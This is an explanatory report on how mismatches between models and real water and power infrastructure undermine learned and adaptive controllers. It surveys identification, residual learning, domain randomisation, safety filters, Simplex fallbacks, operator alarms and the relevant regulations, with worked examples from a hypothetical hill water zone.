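Suppose the hill zone's controller has always followed the same rule and changed the pump speed by half a percentage point for each metre of pressure error, so that u = −0.5y. The basic equation then becomes

y(k+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(k)

If each error in the logs is 0.4 times the one before, the engineer learns that a − 0.5b = 0.4, which is one equation with two unknowns. Both a = 0.95, b = 1.1 and a = 0.5, b = 0.2 satisfy it, and another ten years of the same logs would not help the engineer tell which pair is correct.

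Suppose the first pair is correct, but the engineer picks the second and designs a new controller to remove the whole error in one step. The controller changes the speed by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points per metre of error. Each step actually multiplies the error by 0.95 − 1.1 × 2.5 = −1.8, so the error changes sign and grows by 80 per cent each time, even though the model fitted the old logs perfectly.

*Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on modeling power grid demand, gives the general result that identification is not feasible when the feedback is constant and no outside signal disturbs the loop. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows that two quantities an engineer could determine with the controller switched off may be impossible to separate while it is running. A more complicated controller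 can make the data informative without an outside signal, according to *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025). Otherwise the engineer has to add a test signal, such as small changes in pump speed.

The signal may have to be large. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a 1990s project to design a faster controller for a sugar mill in Queensland. The controller could change the mill's speed and the opening of a flap that let in the cane. Cane varieties differed so much that the engineers had to vary the speed by 30 per cent of its full range and the flap by 20 per cent to see any effect. Even then, their first model was accurate only for slow changes, because the old, slow controller was running during the test, and the new controller they built from it performed poorly. They repeated the test with a faster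 controller running, and the model from that test led to the controller the mill accepted.

The tests also overturned the long-held belief that the flap directly regulates the mill's torque. The old controller used it that way, but in the fitted models its effect on torque kept coming out at about zero. When the engineers turned off the feedback and moved the flap for about eight minutes, the torque hardly changed. The old controller had worked for years indirectly. When cane piled up, the controller sped up the mill, which reduced the torque, and it then responded to the low torque by opening the flap. Years of acceptable operation are therefore weak evidence that anyone understands why a plant works.

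Test signals like these could be dangerous on worn equipment. In the hill zone without its tank, a 20-point change in pump speed would change the outlet pressure by about 22 metres, which could burst a corroded pipe. Kawachi (2025), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, notes that safety and hardware wear limit how much data engineers can collect, so hazardous conditions stay poorly modelled. A weaker signal can work if the test lasts longer, but against random noise, a signal a quarter as large needs a test about 16 times as long for the same accuracy.

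Pressure readings alone would not reveal the shut valve on the hill, even with a strong test signal, because rougher pipes would produce the same readings. Closing each main in turn would reveal the valve but could leave the top streets without water, so temporary flow meters are safer.

### Residual learning: keep the model and learn its errors

Instead of looking for the cause of each error, an engineer can keep the physical model and train a second model to predict how wrong it will be. This is called residual learning. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, developed a version for power grids at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. At each time step,

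corrected prediction = operator's model + learned correction

The prediction covers generator angles, frequencies and voltages. To train the correction, the researchers replay a disturbance in the operator's model, subtract the simulated response from the measured one, and have a neural network learn how the difference develops.

Their first example has 20 generators in five groups. In the operator's model, the damping coefficient D is 2.0 and the generators settle in about 3 seconds. In the "actual" system, D is 0.25 and they are still swinging after 8 seconds. These times fit the usual formula, in which a small swing shrinks in proportion to e^(−Dt/2) with the inertia used here. That leaves 5 per cent of the swing after 3 seconds in the first case and 37 per cent after 8 seconds in the second. Mukherjee and colleagues also weakened the links between generators in the second system, but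 the links mainly affect how fast the generators swing. With the learned correction, the operator's model reproduced the lasting swings. The official model of the western American grid in 1996 had the same kind of error as the uncorrected model.

The main test used a standard 68-bus grid with added inverters. The "actual" grid had less inertia than the operator's model, a third of its damping, and inverters with 2.1 per cent droop instead of 1 per cent. The researchers trained three types of neural network on 1,000 ten-second simulations of sudden changes in demand.

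They then changed the "actual" grid again and adapted each network with only 50 new simulations. They froze the network's early layers, retrained the later ones, and mixed in some of the original data to keep it accurate on the first grid. The table shows the average (root-mean-square) error across all quantities.

| Model | Error, first "actual" grid | Reduction | Error, changed grid after adaptation | Reduction |
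|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's model alone | 0.080 | – | 0.096 | – |
| With LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.011 | 86% | 0.015 | 85% |
| With neural ODE (learns a differential equation) | 0.011 | 86% | 0.016 | 83% |
| With transformer | 0.009 | 88% | 0.023 | 77% |

The transformer was the most accurate network on the first grid and the least accurate after the change. Retraining its later layers did not capture the new swing frequencies, so the researchers had to add trainable layers. A utility whose plant drifts should therefore not choose a network by its initial accuracy alone.

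Both "actual" grids were simulations. They used the same equations as the operator's model with different parameters, so the test shows that a network can learn the effects of wrong parameters, but not whether it could compensate for a missing control system, one of the errors in the 1996 model. The data were also clean and plentiful. A real utility may wait years for 50 informative disturbances, and has to replay each one with the right power flows, switch positions and settings. If its records have a switch in the wrong position, the network will learn the effect of that error as if it were the grid's behaviour.

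The networks also need the first second of real errors before they can predict the rest. An operator can measure those errors during a disturbance, but a designer training a controller on simulated faults has no such measurements. The method as tested is therefore better suited to following a disturbance than to improving a training simulator.

In the hill zone, residual learning would solve half the problem. With a sensor in the top streets, it would learn that the head there is lower than the model predicts by 0.0025 times the square of the flow, or 9 metres at 60 litres per second. An optimiser using the corrected model would no longer lower the setpoint to 48 metres. But if a crew closed the working main at night, when the flow was 10 litres per second, the corrected model would predict a loss of less than a metre through a main that is actually shut.

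The correction is still useful for diagnosis. A correction that grows with the square of the flow, for example, suggests extra resistance in a pipe, which an engineer can look for. Ordinary retraining would spread the same information across thousands of network weights, where it would be hard to interpret.

### Domain randomisation: train on many possible plants

If nobody can measure a parameter, a designer can train the controller to cope with a range of values. Domain randomisation changes the simulator's parameters at the start of each training run, so the policy has to work on many different plants.

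The hill zone shows why this worsens ordinary performance. Suppose the designer does not know whether the tank is connected. One point of pump speed adds 0.2 metres of pressure if it is and 1.1 metres if it is not. For simplicity, let a = 0.95 in both cases. If the controller changes the speed by K points per metre of error, each step multiplies the error by 0.95 − bK.

| Controller | K | Factor with tank | Factor without tank |
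|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the zone with its tank | 4.75 | 0 | −4.28 |
| Tuned for the zone without its tank | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Best worst case | 1.46 | 0.66 | −0.66 |

The compromise controller is stable whether or not the tank is connected. But when the tank is connected, the compromise leaves 66 per cent of the error after one step, while the first controller leaves none. RL usually maximises average reward instead of guarding against the worst case, so a policy may also favour whichever plant appears most often in training.

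*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* measures this drawback on a machine that reproduces the vibration of a car's drivetrain. In training, the masses, the damping and the play between moving parts (backlash) varied by up to 50 per cent either way. The table compares the errors of a fixed controller designed from the nominal model, a policy trained with randomisation, and the two combined.

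| Test | Fixed controller | Randomised RL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nominal plant | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, random plants | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, extreme plants | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Real machine, normal backlash | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Real machine, 50% more backlash | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The randomised policy's error was 66 per cent higher than the fixed controller's when the model was right, and 11 per cent lower at the extremes. On the real machine its error was about 50 per cent higher in both tests, even though its training had included the larger backlash. The researchers suspect friction and spring behaviour that their simulator left out, and they list weakness against such effects as a limitation. The combined controller did slightly better than the fixed one, which suggests that randomised training is better used to improve a sound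 controller than to replace it.

Kawachi found a different drawback of randomisation when training a small two-wheeled robot to balance. In simulation, randomisation increased the range of robots the controller could balance but reduced its margin around the real one. Heavy robots were easier to balance, and the controller performed best at about 2 kilograms, although no robot in its training had weighed more than 0.8 kilograms. The controller oscillated persistently on the real robot.

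A second version kept the network's responses close to settings that had worked on the real robot and received the robot's parameters as inputs. It behaved much the same in simulation and reality, but only matched a well-tuned conventional controller. The parameter values that worked best were not the robot's real ones, so giving a controller the figures from an as-built record may not help even if the record is accurate.

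### Why a range of pipe roughness does not cover a shut valve

Randomisation covers only the kinds of error that the designer includes. Suppose training varies the resistance of both mains on the hill by up to 50 per cent in either direction. At 60 litres per second, the simulated head loss ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 metres, but the shut valve makes the real loss 12 metres.

Widening the range to a fourfold resistance would include that figure, and the policy might learn to keep enough pressure on ordinary evenings. But every simulated zone would still have two routes up the hill. The top streets would never lose their water in simulation because a crew closed one main, so the policy would never learn to avoid depending on the second route.

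The designer has to vary the valve positions themselves to cover the shut valve. Twenty valves have about a million combinations of open and shut. If at most two differ from the record, there are only 211, which a simulator could easily handle. But these combinations leave out any valve or cross-connection that is missing from the map. The policy also needs a reading that distinguishes the zones, which the controller in the evening-peak example lacked.

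### Online adaptation: change the controller in service

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, which may suit equipment that slowly wears out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* how a small omission from the model can make such a controller fail.

The algorithm in their example used a model of a simple plant that moves steadily towards a new value after each change. Such a plant stays stable under feedback however strongly the controller reacts. Their simulated plant also had a faster response that was missing from the algorithm's model, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and by a standard stability test, the simulated plant becomes unstable once the gain passes about 17.

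They kept the target constant at 2 and added a regular oscillation of 0.5 to the measurement. In simplified form, the algorithm adjusts the gain by this rule:

rate of change of gain = error × measurement

The oscillation appears in both the error and the measurement. If its remaining amplitude is c, their product contains c² × sin²(ωt), where ω is the frequency and t is time. This term is never negative and averages c²/2, so it keeps pushing the gain upwards. Halving the oscillation makes the drift four times slower but doesn't stop it. In the simulation, the gain kept rising while the output settled into a steady ripple that looked acceptable, so an operator watching only the output would have had no warning before the loop suddenly became unstable.

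Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the existing algorithms were not serious alternatives to other methods. In the journal version (1985), they accepted using the algorithms where backup controllers or other "safety nets" could guarantee stability.

Karl Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, gave a different explanation in a reply printed with the journal version. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one setting, and the algorithm was adjusting two. Many pairs of settings worked equally well, and the disturbance pushed the controller from one pair to the next until it reached a dangerous one. The hill zone's logs had the same weakness, because many pairs of a and b fitted them. Åström suggested monitoring how much information the signals provide, and adding a test signal or switching off adaptation when they provide too little.

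Later designs limit the drift. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that keeping the settings within fixed bounds prevents the signals from growing without limit for a class of plants that includes the 1983 example. This doesn't guarantee good control, because a bounded pressure swing can still be large enough to burst an old pipe.

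Model error remains a problem when the model is a neural network. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability only while the effects missing from the model stay below a threshold. A larger network can reduce those effects by fitting the plant better, but it can also lower the threshold. According to Bitmead, few adaptive controllers are used outside telecommunications, even after decades of research.

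Adaptation is especially risky when the measurement is wrong. The hill zone's mislabelled sensor always shows the same pressure shortfall. Under the rule above, that constant error would keep raising the gain, even though no change in pump speed could correct it.

### Can AI recover lost code and maps?

Sometimes the missing information survives inside equipment that still works. Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, can outlast every copy of their source code. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, could rewrite such a program from logs of its inputs and outputs. Software ran Claude's version on the recorded inputs and returned any mismatches for Claude to correct. Claude could request at most three of these checks.

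Of 47 recovered programs, 43 reproduced their recordings exactly. On average they agreed with the original 94 per cent of the time on new random inputs, but only 83 per cent on inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour. One program matched its recording exactly but agreed with the original only 13 per cent of the time on those inputs. Most errors were in parts of the program that never ran during the recording, such as a reset after a fault. For 31 programs with such errors, adding one recording of rare behaviour raised agreement on a fresh test from 80 to 98 per cent.

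A conventional method without a language model matched 97 per cent of the recorded steps but only 40 per cent of the unseen ones, so a match with the recording is weak evidence that a method will match unseen steps.

Chang and Khan also used data from a water-treatment testbed in which a real Siemens controller ran a simulated plant. Claude recovered rules for a pump and a valve from one day of logs. The rules explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the pump and valve commands over 64 hours of unseen data. The recovered program also detected an attack on the pump, with 12 false alarms.

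An engineer can run recovered code in shadow mode beside the old controller and compare their commands as new situations arise. Rare branches, such as the response to a failed sensor, need a deliberate test. If the compiled program can be copied to a spare controller, the engineer can feed it false readings without touching the plant. Otherwise the test may have to wait for a shutdown. Recovered code that exactly reproduces the original can preserve its mistakes. Thirty of the original programs came with 275 written rules, most of them about safety, and the programs violated two of those rules.

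A recovered pipe map is much harder to check, because there is no running copy to compare it with. Software could read a scanned drawing correctly and still get the network wrong if a crew moved a pipe after the drawing was made. It could also infer the layout from pressure readings, but those can be misleading, as the shut valve showed, so a crew may have to dig up a buried pipe to be sure. The map should mark each inferred pipe or valve as unconfirmed until someone has checked it, so that nobody mistakes it for a surveyed one.

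### Matching the method to the mismatch

The four methods are most useful when the model's parameters are wrong. An error in the model's structure or in a measurement usually requires something else as well. The choice among the four depends mainly on what an engineer can safely measure.

| Mismatch | Best approach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter, safe to test | System identification | Logs from steady operation may fit many different values |
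| Wrong parameter, unsafe to test | Domain randomisation over a realistic range | Poorer performance on the actual plant |
| Repeated error with an unknown cause | Residual learning | The correction fails when the plant's configuration changes |
| Slow wear | Online adaptation within fixed bounds | Settings drift while the output looks normal |
| Wrong structure | Field checks, recovered code, and training with different valve or switch positions | Nobody includes the configuration that actually exists |
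| False measurement | An independent instrument | Every method that learns from the reading also learns its error |

An engineer should check the instruments first, then the structure, and only then fit the parameters. Fitting can hide an earlier mistake by producing a plausible value, as it did in the leak search by Sophocleous and colleagues.

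## Can limits, fallback controllers and operators catch the error in time?

Even with a corrected model and a tolerant controller, a utility has to plan for bad commands. Three kinds of safeguard can stop them from doing harm: limits on the controller's commands, automatic switching to a simpler fallback controller, and protective devices, such as relief valves, that work without any controller. Operators supervise all three.

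*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which automatic switching saved a life. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor radioed him for the third time to recover, collision-avoidance software took over, levelled the wings and pulled up. The software depended on an accurate digital terrain map, which is much easier to keep up to date than a map of buried valves.

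As the accidents showed, safeguards that share a weakness can fail together. Suppose a limit and a fallback switch each miss 10 in 100 bad commands. In process safety, a safeguard that fails more often than that may not count as an independent layer of protection, according to *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, 2017). If the two safeguards' misses are unrelated, both miss the same command only once in 100. But if half of each safeguard's misses come from errors in a pipe map that both use, they miss about 5 in 100 together, and a third safeguard that uses the same map barely improves on that. The test for each safeguard is therefore whether it shares a sensor, a record or a model with the controller it guards.

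### A limit computed from the wrong map

Software can enforce a limit with a control barrier function, a formula h that measures how much room is left. It is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the hill zone, h could be the head in the top streets minus the required 20 metres. A filter then checks each command before it reaches the plant, using the rule in Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*:

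predicted next h − c ≥ (1 − γ) × present h

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining room that one command may use up, and c is a margin for errors in the model. If a command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the closest one that passes.

Suppose γ is 0.25, c is zero and the flow is 60 litres per second. The top streets have no sensor, so the software calculates h from the pipe map, which shows both mains open. The learned controller again requests a setpoint reduction from 60 metres to 48, and the filter allows it in steps.

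| Step | Setpoint (metres) | h calculated from the map | Real h, with one main shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 57 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 54.8 | 6.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 5.1 | −3.9 |

The second step takes the top streets below the limit, while the software still shows nearly 7 metres to spare. Further steps bring the setpoint close to 48 metres, and every command passes the test.

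Trakas and colleagues show that the rule works if c is at least as large as the model's error. Here that requires a margin of 9 metres and a sensor in the top streets to measure the present h. But the error grows with flow, and at 70 litres per second it is 12 metres. With a margin that large, the outlet would need 61 metres of head, but the pump can reach only 60 at full speed. No command would pass the filter, even in a zone where both mains are open and the top streets have 31 metres.

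Trakas and colleagues avoid guessing by starting with a large margin and reducing it as evidence accumulates. In a simplified version of their method, a score starts at 1, rises by 5 per cent each time the model's error stays within a smaller margin, and falls by 45 per cent each time it doesn't. The software adopts the smaller margin once the score reaches 20, which takes 62 good readings in a row. They tested the method on simulated robots. It assumes engineers already know one margin that is always safe.

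Sixty-two readings from ordinary nights are weak evidence of what will happen on the night when a crew closes the working main. Without a sensor in the top streets, the result would be even worse, because the software would compare the map's prediction with an estimate from the same map, find no error, and use the smallest margin available.

Barrier functions also require exact knowledge of the plant's state, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, so a false reading can make both the controller and its filter fail. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) add in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* that a filter changes the feedback loop whenever it intervenes, and can make the loop unstable even while keeping the plant within its limit.

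Power grid control offers a clear example of a shared model. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the simulation puts any line above 98 per cent of its rating, the filter replaces the action with doing nothing. After forced line outages on a small simulated grid, a reinforcement learning agent survived an average of 50 out of 200 time steps without the filter and 158 with it. Peak loading still averaged 114 per cent with the filter, presumably because doing nothing can't relieve a line that is already overloaded. An agent with a two-level design and the same kind of filter survived all 200 steps.

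The filter made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the grid, so the test could not show what happens when the filter's model of the grid has a switch in the wrong position. Malik lists the reliance on this simulator as a limitation. The safety layer in *SAVER* (2021), a learned voltage controller, also uses the grid's network information, so it would have the same problem.

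*Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that starts with a range of possible networks instead of a single map. It discards those that the voltage readings contradict, and keeps a margin within the voltage limits to allow for what it has not yet learned. The paper proves that the controller can break the limits only a finite number of times, provided the real network is within the original range.

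On the hill, a cruder limit that never let the setpoint go below 60 metres would have worked better than the map-based one. It would have given up most of the savings, but it would have relied on years of adequate service instead of a calculation.

### When should the fallback controller take over?

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for automatic switching. It combines a high-performance controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simpler fallback and a switch that engineers can check thoroughly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers because testing before launch can't reveal everything they will do.

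In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the switch predicts where the learned controller's command would take the plant. If the predicted state is in a "safe set", the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, it uses the fallback's command instead. The safe set contains only states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken any limit, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

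Suppose the hill zone has its storage tank connected, and the evening peak draws 70 litres per second for two hours. With a new pump, the fallback can send 60 litres per second up the hill. The tank has to supply the other 10, or 72 cubic metres over the peak. A tank that holds 50 cubic metres when the peak begins is already outside the safe set, even though it isn't empty.

The switch also needs a margin, because the tank can drain between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin from the plant's fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks. If the pump stopped, the tank would lose 70 litres per second, or 21 cubic metres in five minutes. A switch that checks every five minutes should therefore hand over to the fallback if the tank holds less than 93 cubic metres at the start of the peak.

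Now suppose the pump has worn, so the fallback can send only 55 litres per second. The tank has to supply the other 15, which takes 108 cubic metres over the peak. If the switch hands over control when the tank holds just under 93 cubic metres, as designed, the tank runs dry after about 103 minutes, 17 minutes before the peak ends. The fallback still runs the program engineers approved, but they approved it for a pump in better condition. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model.

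Wear also makes the cruder limit less effective. Even at full speed, the worn pump from the first section reaches only 54 metres at the outlet when delivering 60 litres per second. With one main shut, the top streets then get 17 metres, so returning to the old 60-metre setpoint no longer protects them.

The fallback also starts from whatever state the learned controller leaves behind. A controller that minimises electricity costs may let the tank run low until power is cheaper, so the fallback may take over when it has the least water to work with. Switching off the learned controller also doesn't cancel commands it has already sent. If it has sent the pump station a schedule that lowers the setpoint at 9 p.m., the setpoint will still drop even if the controller is switched off at 8. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues for cancelling such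 pending commands.

The switch can share a sensor with the controller, as well as a model. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 120 cubic metres, the learned controller will keep draining the tank and the switch will not intervene. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing signals and unreasonable values, but a stuck reading of 120 would pass both. Comparing the level reading with the flow in and out of the tank would reveal the fault.

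Some designs don't need engineers to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the system is running. A utility could then update an old fallback more easily, but checks that predict a command's effect still need an accurate model of the worn pump.

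Guarding each station separately is also not enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that this can miss interactions between components. For example, two pump stations fed by the same main could each pass a check of its own effect on the main's pressure, but together lower that pressure too far.

Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the plant re-enters the safe set, control may pass back and forth rapidly, which can wear out valves and motors. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). A middle option is to wait until an operator has found out why the fallback took over. With either of the slower options, the fallback may have to run the plant for days or longer,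 so it needs regular trials on the real equipment. In the tank example, a trial on a quiet night would not reveal the shortage, because the worn pump falls short only at the peak.

### A relief valve doesn't need the map

Suppose the error is now that the map shows the valve to the storage tank as open when it is closed. The outlet pressure is 60 metres, the flow is 50 litres per second, and the old pipes can safely take 65 metres. To refill the tank, the learned controller sends a command to raise the pump speed by 8 percentage points.

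The software limit uses the earlier gain of 0.2 metres per point, which applies with the tank connected, so it predicts a pressure of 61.6 metres and allows the command. Without the tank, the real gain is 1.1 metres per point, and the pressure reaches 69 metres.

A relief valve at the pump outlet has a spring that holds a disc shut against the water. At 65 metres of head, the water pushes on a 50-square-centimetre disc with about 3,200 newtons. If the engineer set the spring to that force, the disc lifts and lets water escape. The valve works without a map, electricity or a pressure reading from the control system.

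The valve can still fail if it has corroded shut or is too small for the flow. The engineer may also have chosen its spring setting from a record that overstates the pipe's strength, so a bad record can affect even this mechanical device. The valve also has to be in the right place, as the regulators connected to the dead main in Massachusetts showed. It protects only against high pressure, so it would not help the top streets when the setpoint is too low. A pressure switch in those streets, wired directly to the pump controls, could raise the pump speed without using the map, but only if the pump was not already at full speed.

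### How much time do operators have?

According to Stauffer and colleagues, an operator responding to an alarm has to detect the problem, work out its cause and take the right action. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that alarms should come early enough to leave time for this before conditions get worse.

The time available to catch an error varies widely. Operators had about 20 seconds in the Spanish cascade of 2025, but a water tank may take an hour or more to empty, which is long enough for a person to help if the alarm level is right. Alarm levels can go out of date in the same way as fallback controllers. If a crew needs 45 minutes to open an emergency connection to the hill zone, an engineer who expects the tank to lose 10 litres per second would set the alarm at 27 cubic metres. With the worn pump, the tank loses 15 litres per second,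 so the crew has only 30 minutes.

Operators may also have too many alarms to handle. In 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and an explosion followed several hours later. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. In the hours before the explosion, operators had failed to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. An unstable controller could similarly set off repeated alarms by pushing a reading back and forth across its alarm level. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites earlier research which found that operators tend to acknowledge such oscillating alarms before finding out where they come from.

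Fatigue makes this harder. Staff at Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005, commonly worked 84 hours in seven days, according to *Buncefield* (Macleod, 2025). Both sites used conventional control systems, but a person supervising a learned controller would have the same limits.

Water companies are trying to learn from these industries. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* describes a UK project, launched in July 2026, that is writing alarm guidelines based on oil and gas standards. The project is also designing an AI tool to help controllers prioritise alarms and find their causes. The tool will work from existing alarm data, so it can't make up for a missing sensor.

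### Trust, routine and practice

False alarms can lead operators to ignore or disable a safeguard. Suppose a monitor checks the plant every five minutes and wrongly triggers the fallback once per 1,000 checks. It will cause about 105 false takeovers a year. If the plant is in real danger twice a year, operators will see about 50 false takeovers for each necessary one. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

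Operators can also trust a controller too much. Hobbs and colleagues cite research finding that people initially assume machines are perfect and quickly lose trust when they see errors. Operators may be used to accepting a controller's advice by the time a hidden failure makes it wrong.

One way to keep operators involved is to let them choose between plans. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines and is used in a transmission operator's control room. The choice is less helpful if all the plans are based on the same faulty map of the grid.

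The best measurements of how manual skill fades without practice come from surgery, so they are only an analogy for operators. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, trainees retested after a year had kept about 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, the median time for a suturing task fell from 218 to 189 seconds over six months among trainees who kept practising, and rose from 196 to 309 seconds among those who stopped.

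These were novices learning fine hand movements, while a control-room operator mostly needs judgement and knowledge of the plant. The results still support regular practice, and a utility could combine it with trials of the fallback controller.

### Where operators do better

An experienced operator may know things that are missing from every database. The technician who shut the valve on the hill may remember doing it. Another may know that customers on the top streets always complain on hot evenings, and suspect a blocked main as soon as the software proposes a lower setpoint. Operators can also send someone to look, or take a call from a customer whose shower has stopped. Both are measurements of the plant that don't depend on the map.

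Utilities could lose much of this knowledge soon. Water Finance & Management reports that nearly a third of experienced operators and maintenance staff will reach retirement age within a decade. Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* observes that filling a vacancy does not replace the previous employee's judgement. Centralised control can also weaken the knowledge of those who stay because, as HSE notes, operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant.

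A utility can preserve some of what operators know by asking them to record why they reject a recommendation. If three operators on different shifts refuse to lower the pressure on the same hill, the utility should send a crew to check the valves before retraining the controller.

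## What do present rules require of AI in infrastructure control?

A pressure sensor in the highest streets or a yearly test of the fallback controller costs money and brings in no revenue, so a utility may pay for them only if a regulator requires it. By December 2026, two kinds of rules were relevant. Power grid rules required owners to compare computer models with real equipment, but regulators had written them for planning studies, not for controllers trained on those models. Rules and guidance on AI covered data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but barely addressed whether the plant matched its records.

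### Voluntary advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. Seven other agencies in North America, Europe and New Zealand helped write it. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, but it is voluntary.

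The agencies advise owners to ask first whether established technology would do the job. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before that happens.

The agencies warn that AI models drift when they receive data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can make them less accurate. But a drift alarm would miss an error that was there from the first day, like the hill zone's shut valve. The agencies also warn that the quality of a model is limited by the quality of its training data, and that good sensor data are hard to collect from equipment spread over a wide area.

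Current guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Approving each command would be impractical in the most advanced deployments. At K-water, for example, an operator would have to approve between 96 and 480 decisions an hour. The guidance also offers a more workable version, in which a person is brought in only when a safety threshold is crossed or a reading from an alternative sensor suggests a problem. This works only if the error crosses one of those thresholds or shows up in one of those readings.

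Testing should begin away from the live system, first on simple test equipment and later on more realistic setups, including "hardware in the loop", which usually means connecting real control hardware to a simulated plant. Such a test can reveal software faults and slow responses without endangering anyone, but not differences between the simulated plant and the real one, such as a valve that is open in the simulation but shut in the plant.

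The guidance barely covers checking physical records. It lists network diagrams, asset inventories and schematics among the data that owners should protect, because an attacker could use them. It mentions older equipment mainly as a compatibility problem, since old systems often lack standard data formats. Its most useful suggestion for a plant with poor records is to train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. A worked example on predicting generator failures calls for historical sensor readings and maintenance records but includes no step for checking those records against the generator.

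### Grid rules that test the model

Two enforceable NERC standards, MOD-026 and MOD-027, address the plant more directly. They require owners of larger generators to record how a generator's voltage or frequency controls respond to a test or a real disturbance, then show that the model responds in the same way. The original versions, which date from 2014, require this every ten years. If a change alters how the voltage controls respond, the owner has 180 days to submit new model data or a plan to verify the model.

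That timetable suits equipment that rarely changes. If an owner retrained a learned voltage controller every month, then on a literal reading the controller could change six times before the owner had to report the first.

A third standard, MOD-033, applies to planning coordinators, the organisations that plan the grid in each area. At least every two years, they must compare their model of normal operation with the real grid, and compare a simulation of a real local disturbance with recordings of it. Each coordinator writes its own guidelines on how large a difference is acceptable. A match on one disturbance is useful but limited evidence that a model is accurate, as the official western model showed on the day of the 1996 blackout.

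These standards are mandatory, and breaking them can lead to large fines. But they cover the models that owners and planners use to study the main grid. They don't require a company that trains a controller to use a validated model, or to check any simplified version it builds for faster training. NERC's authority also excludes local distribution, so the standards didn't cover the wrong phase labels on the North Carolina feeders.

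NERC added a narrower demand on 20 May 2025, after finding widespread errors in the models of solar, wind and battery plants. It sent an alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), to registered generator owners, transmission owners and grid planners. The alert is Level 3, which means NERC considers the listed actions essential.

The designer of a learned controller would want several of the actions. Before a new plant enters full commercial operation, tests should show that its model has the settings installed in the field and behaves like the real plant. Transmission owners and planners should also review existing plants and correct their models. Generator owners should check that a software update has not reset the controls to factory values. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, NERC recommends testing a standard model against the plant's measured performance.

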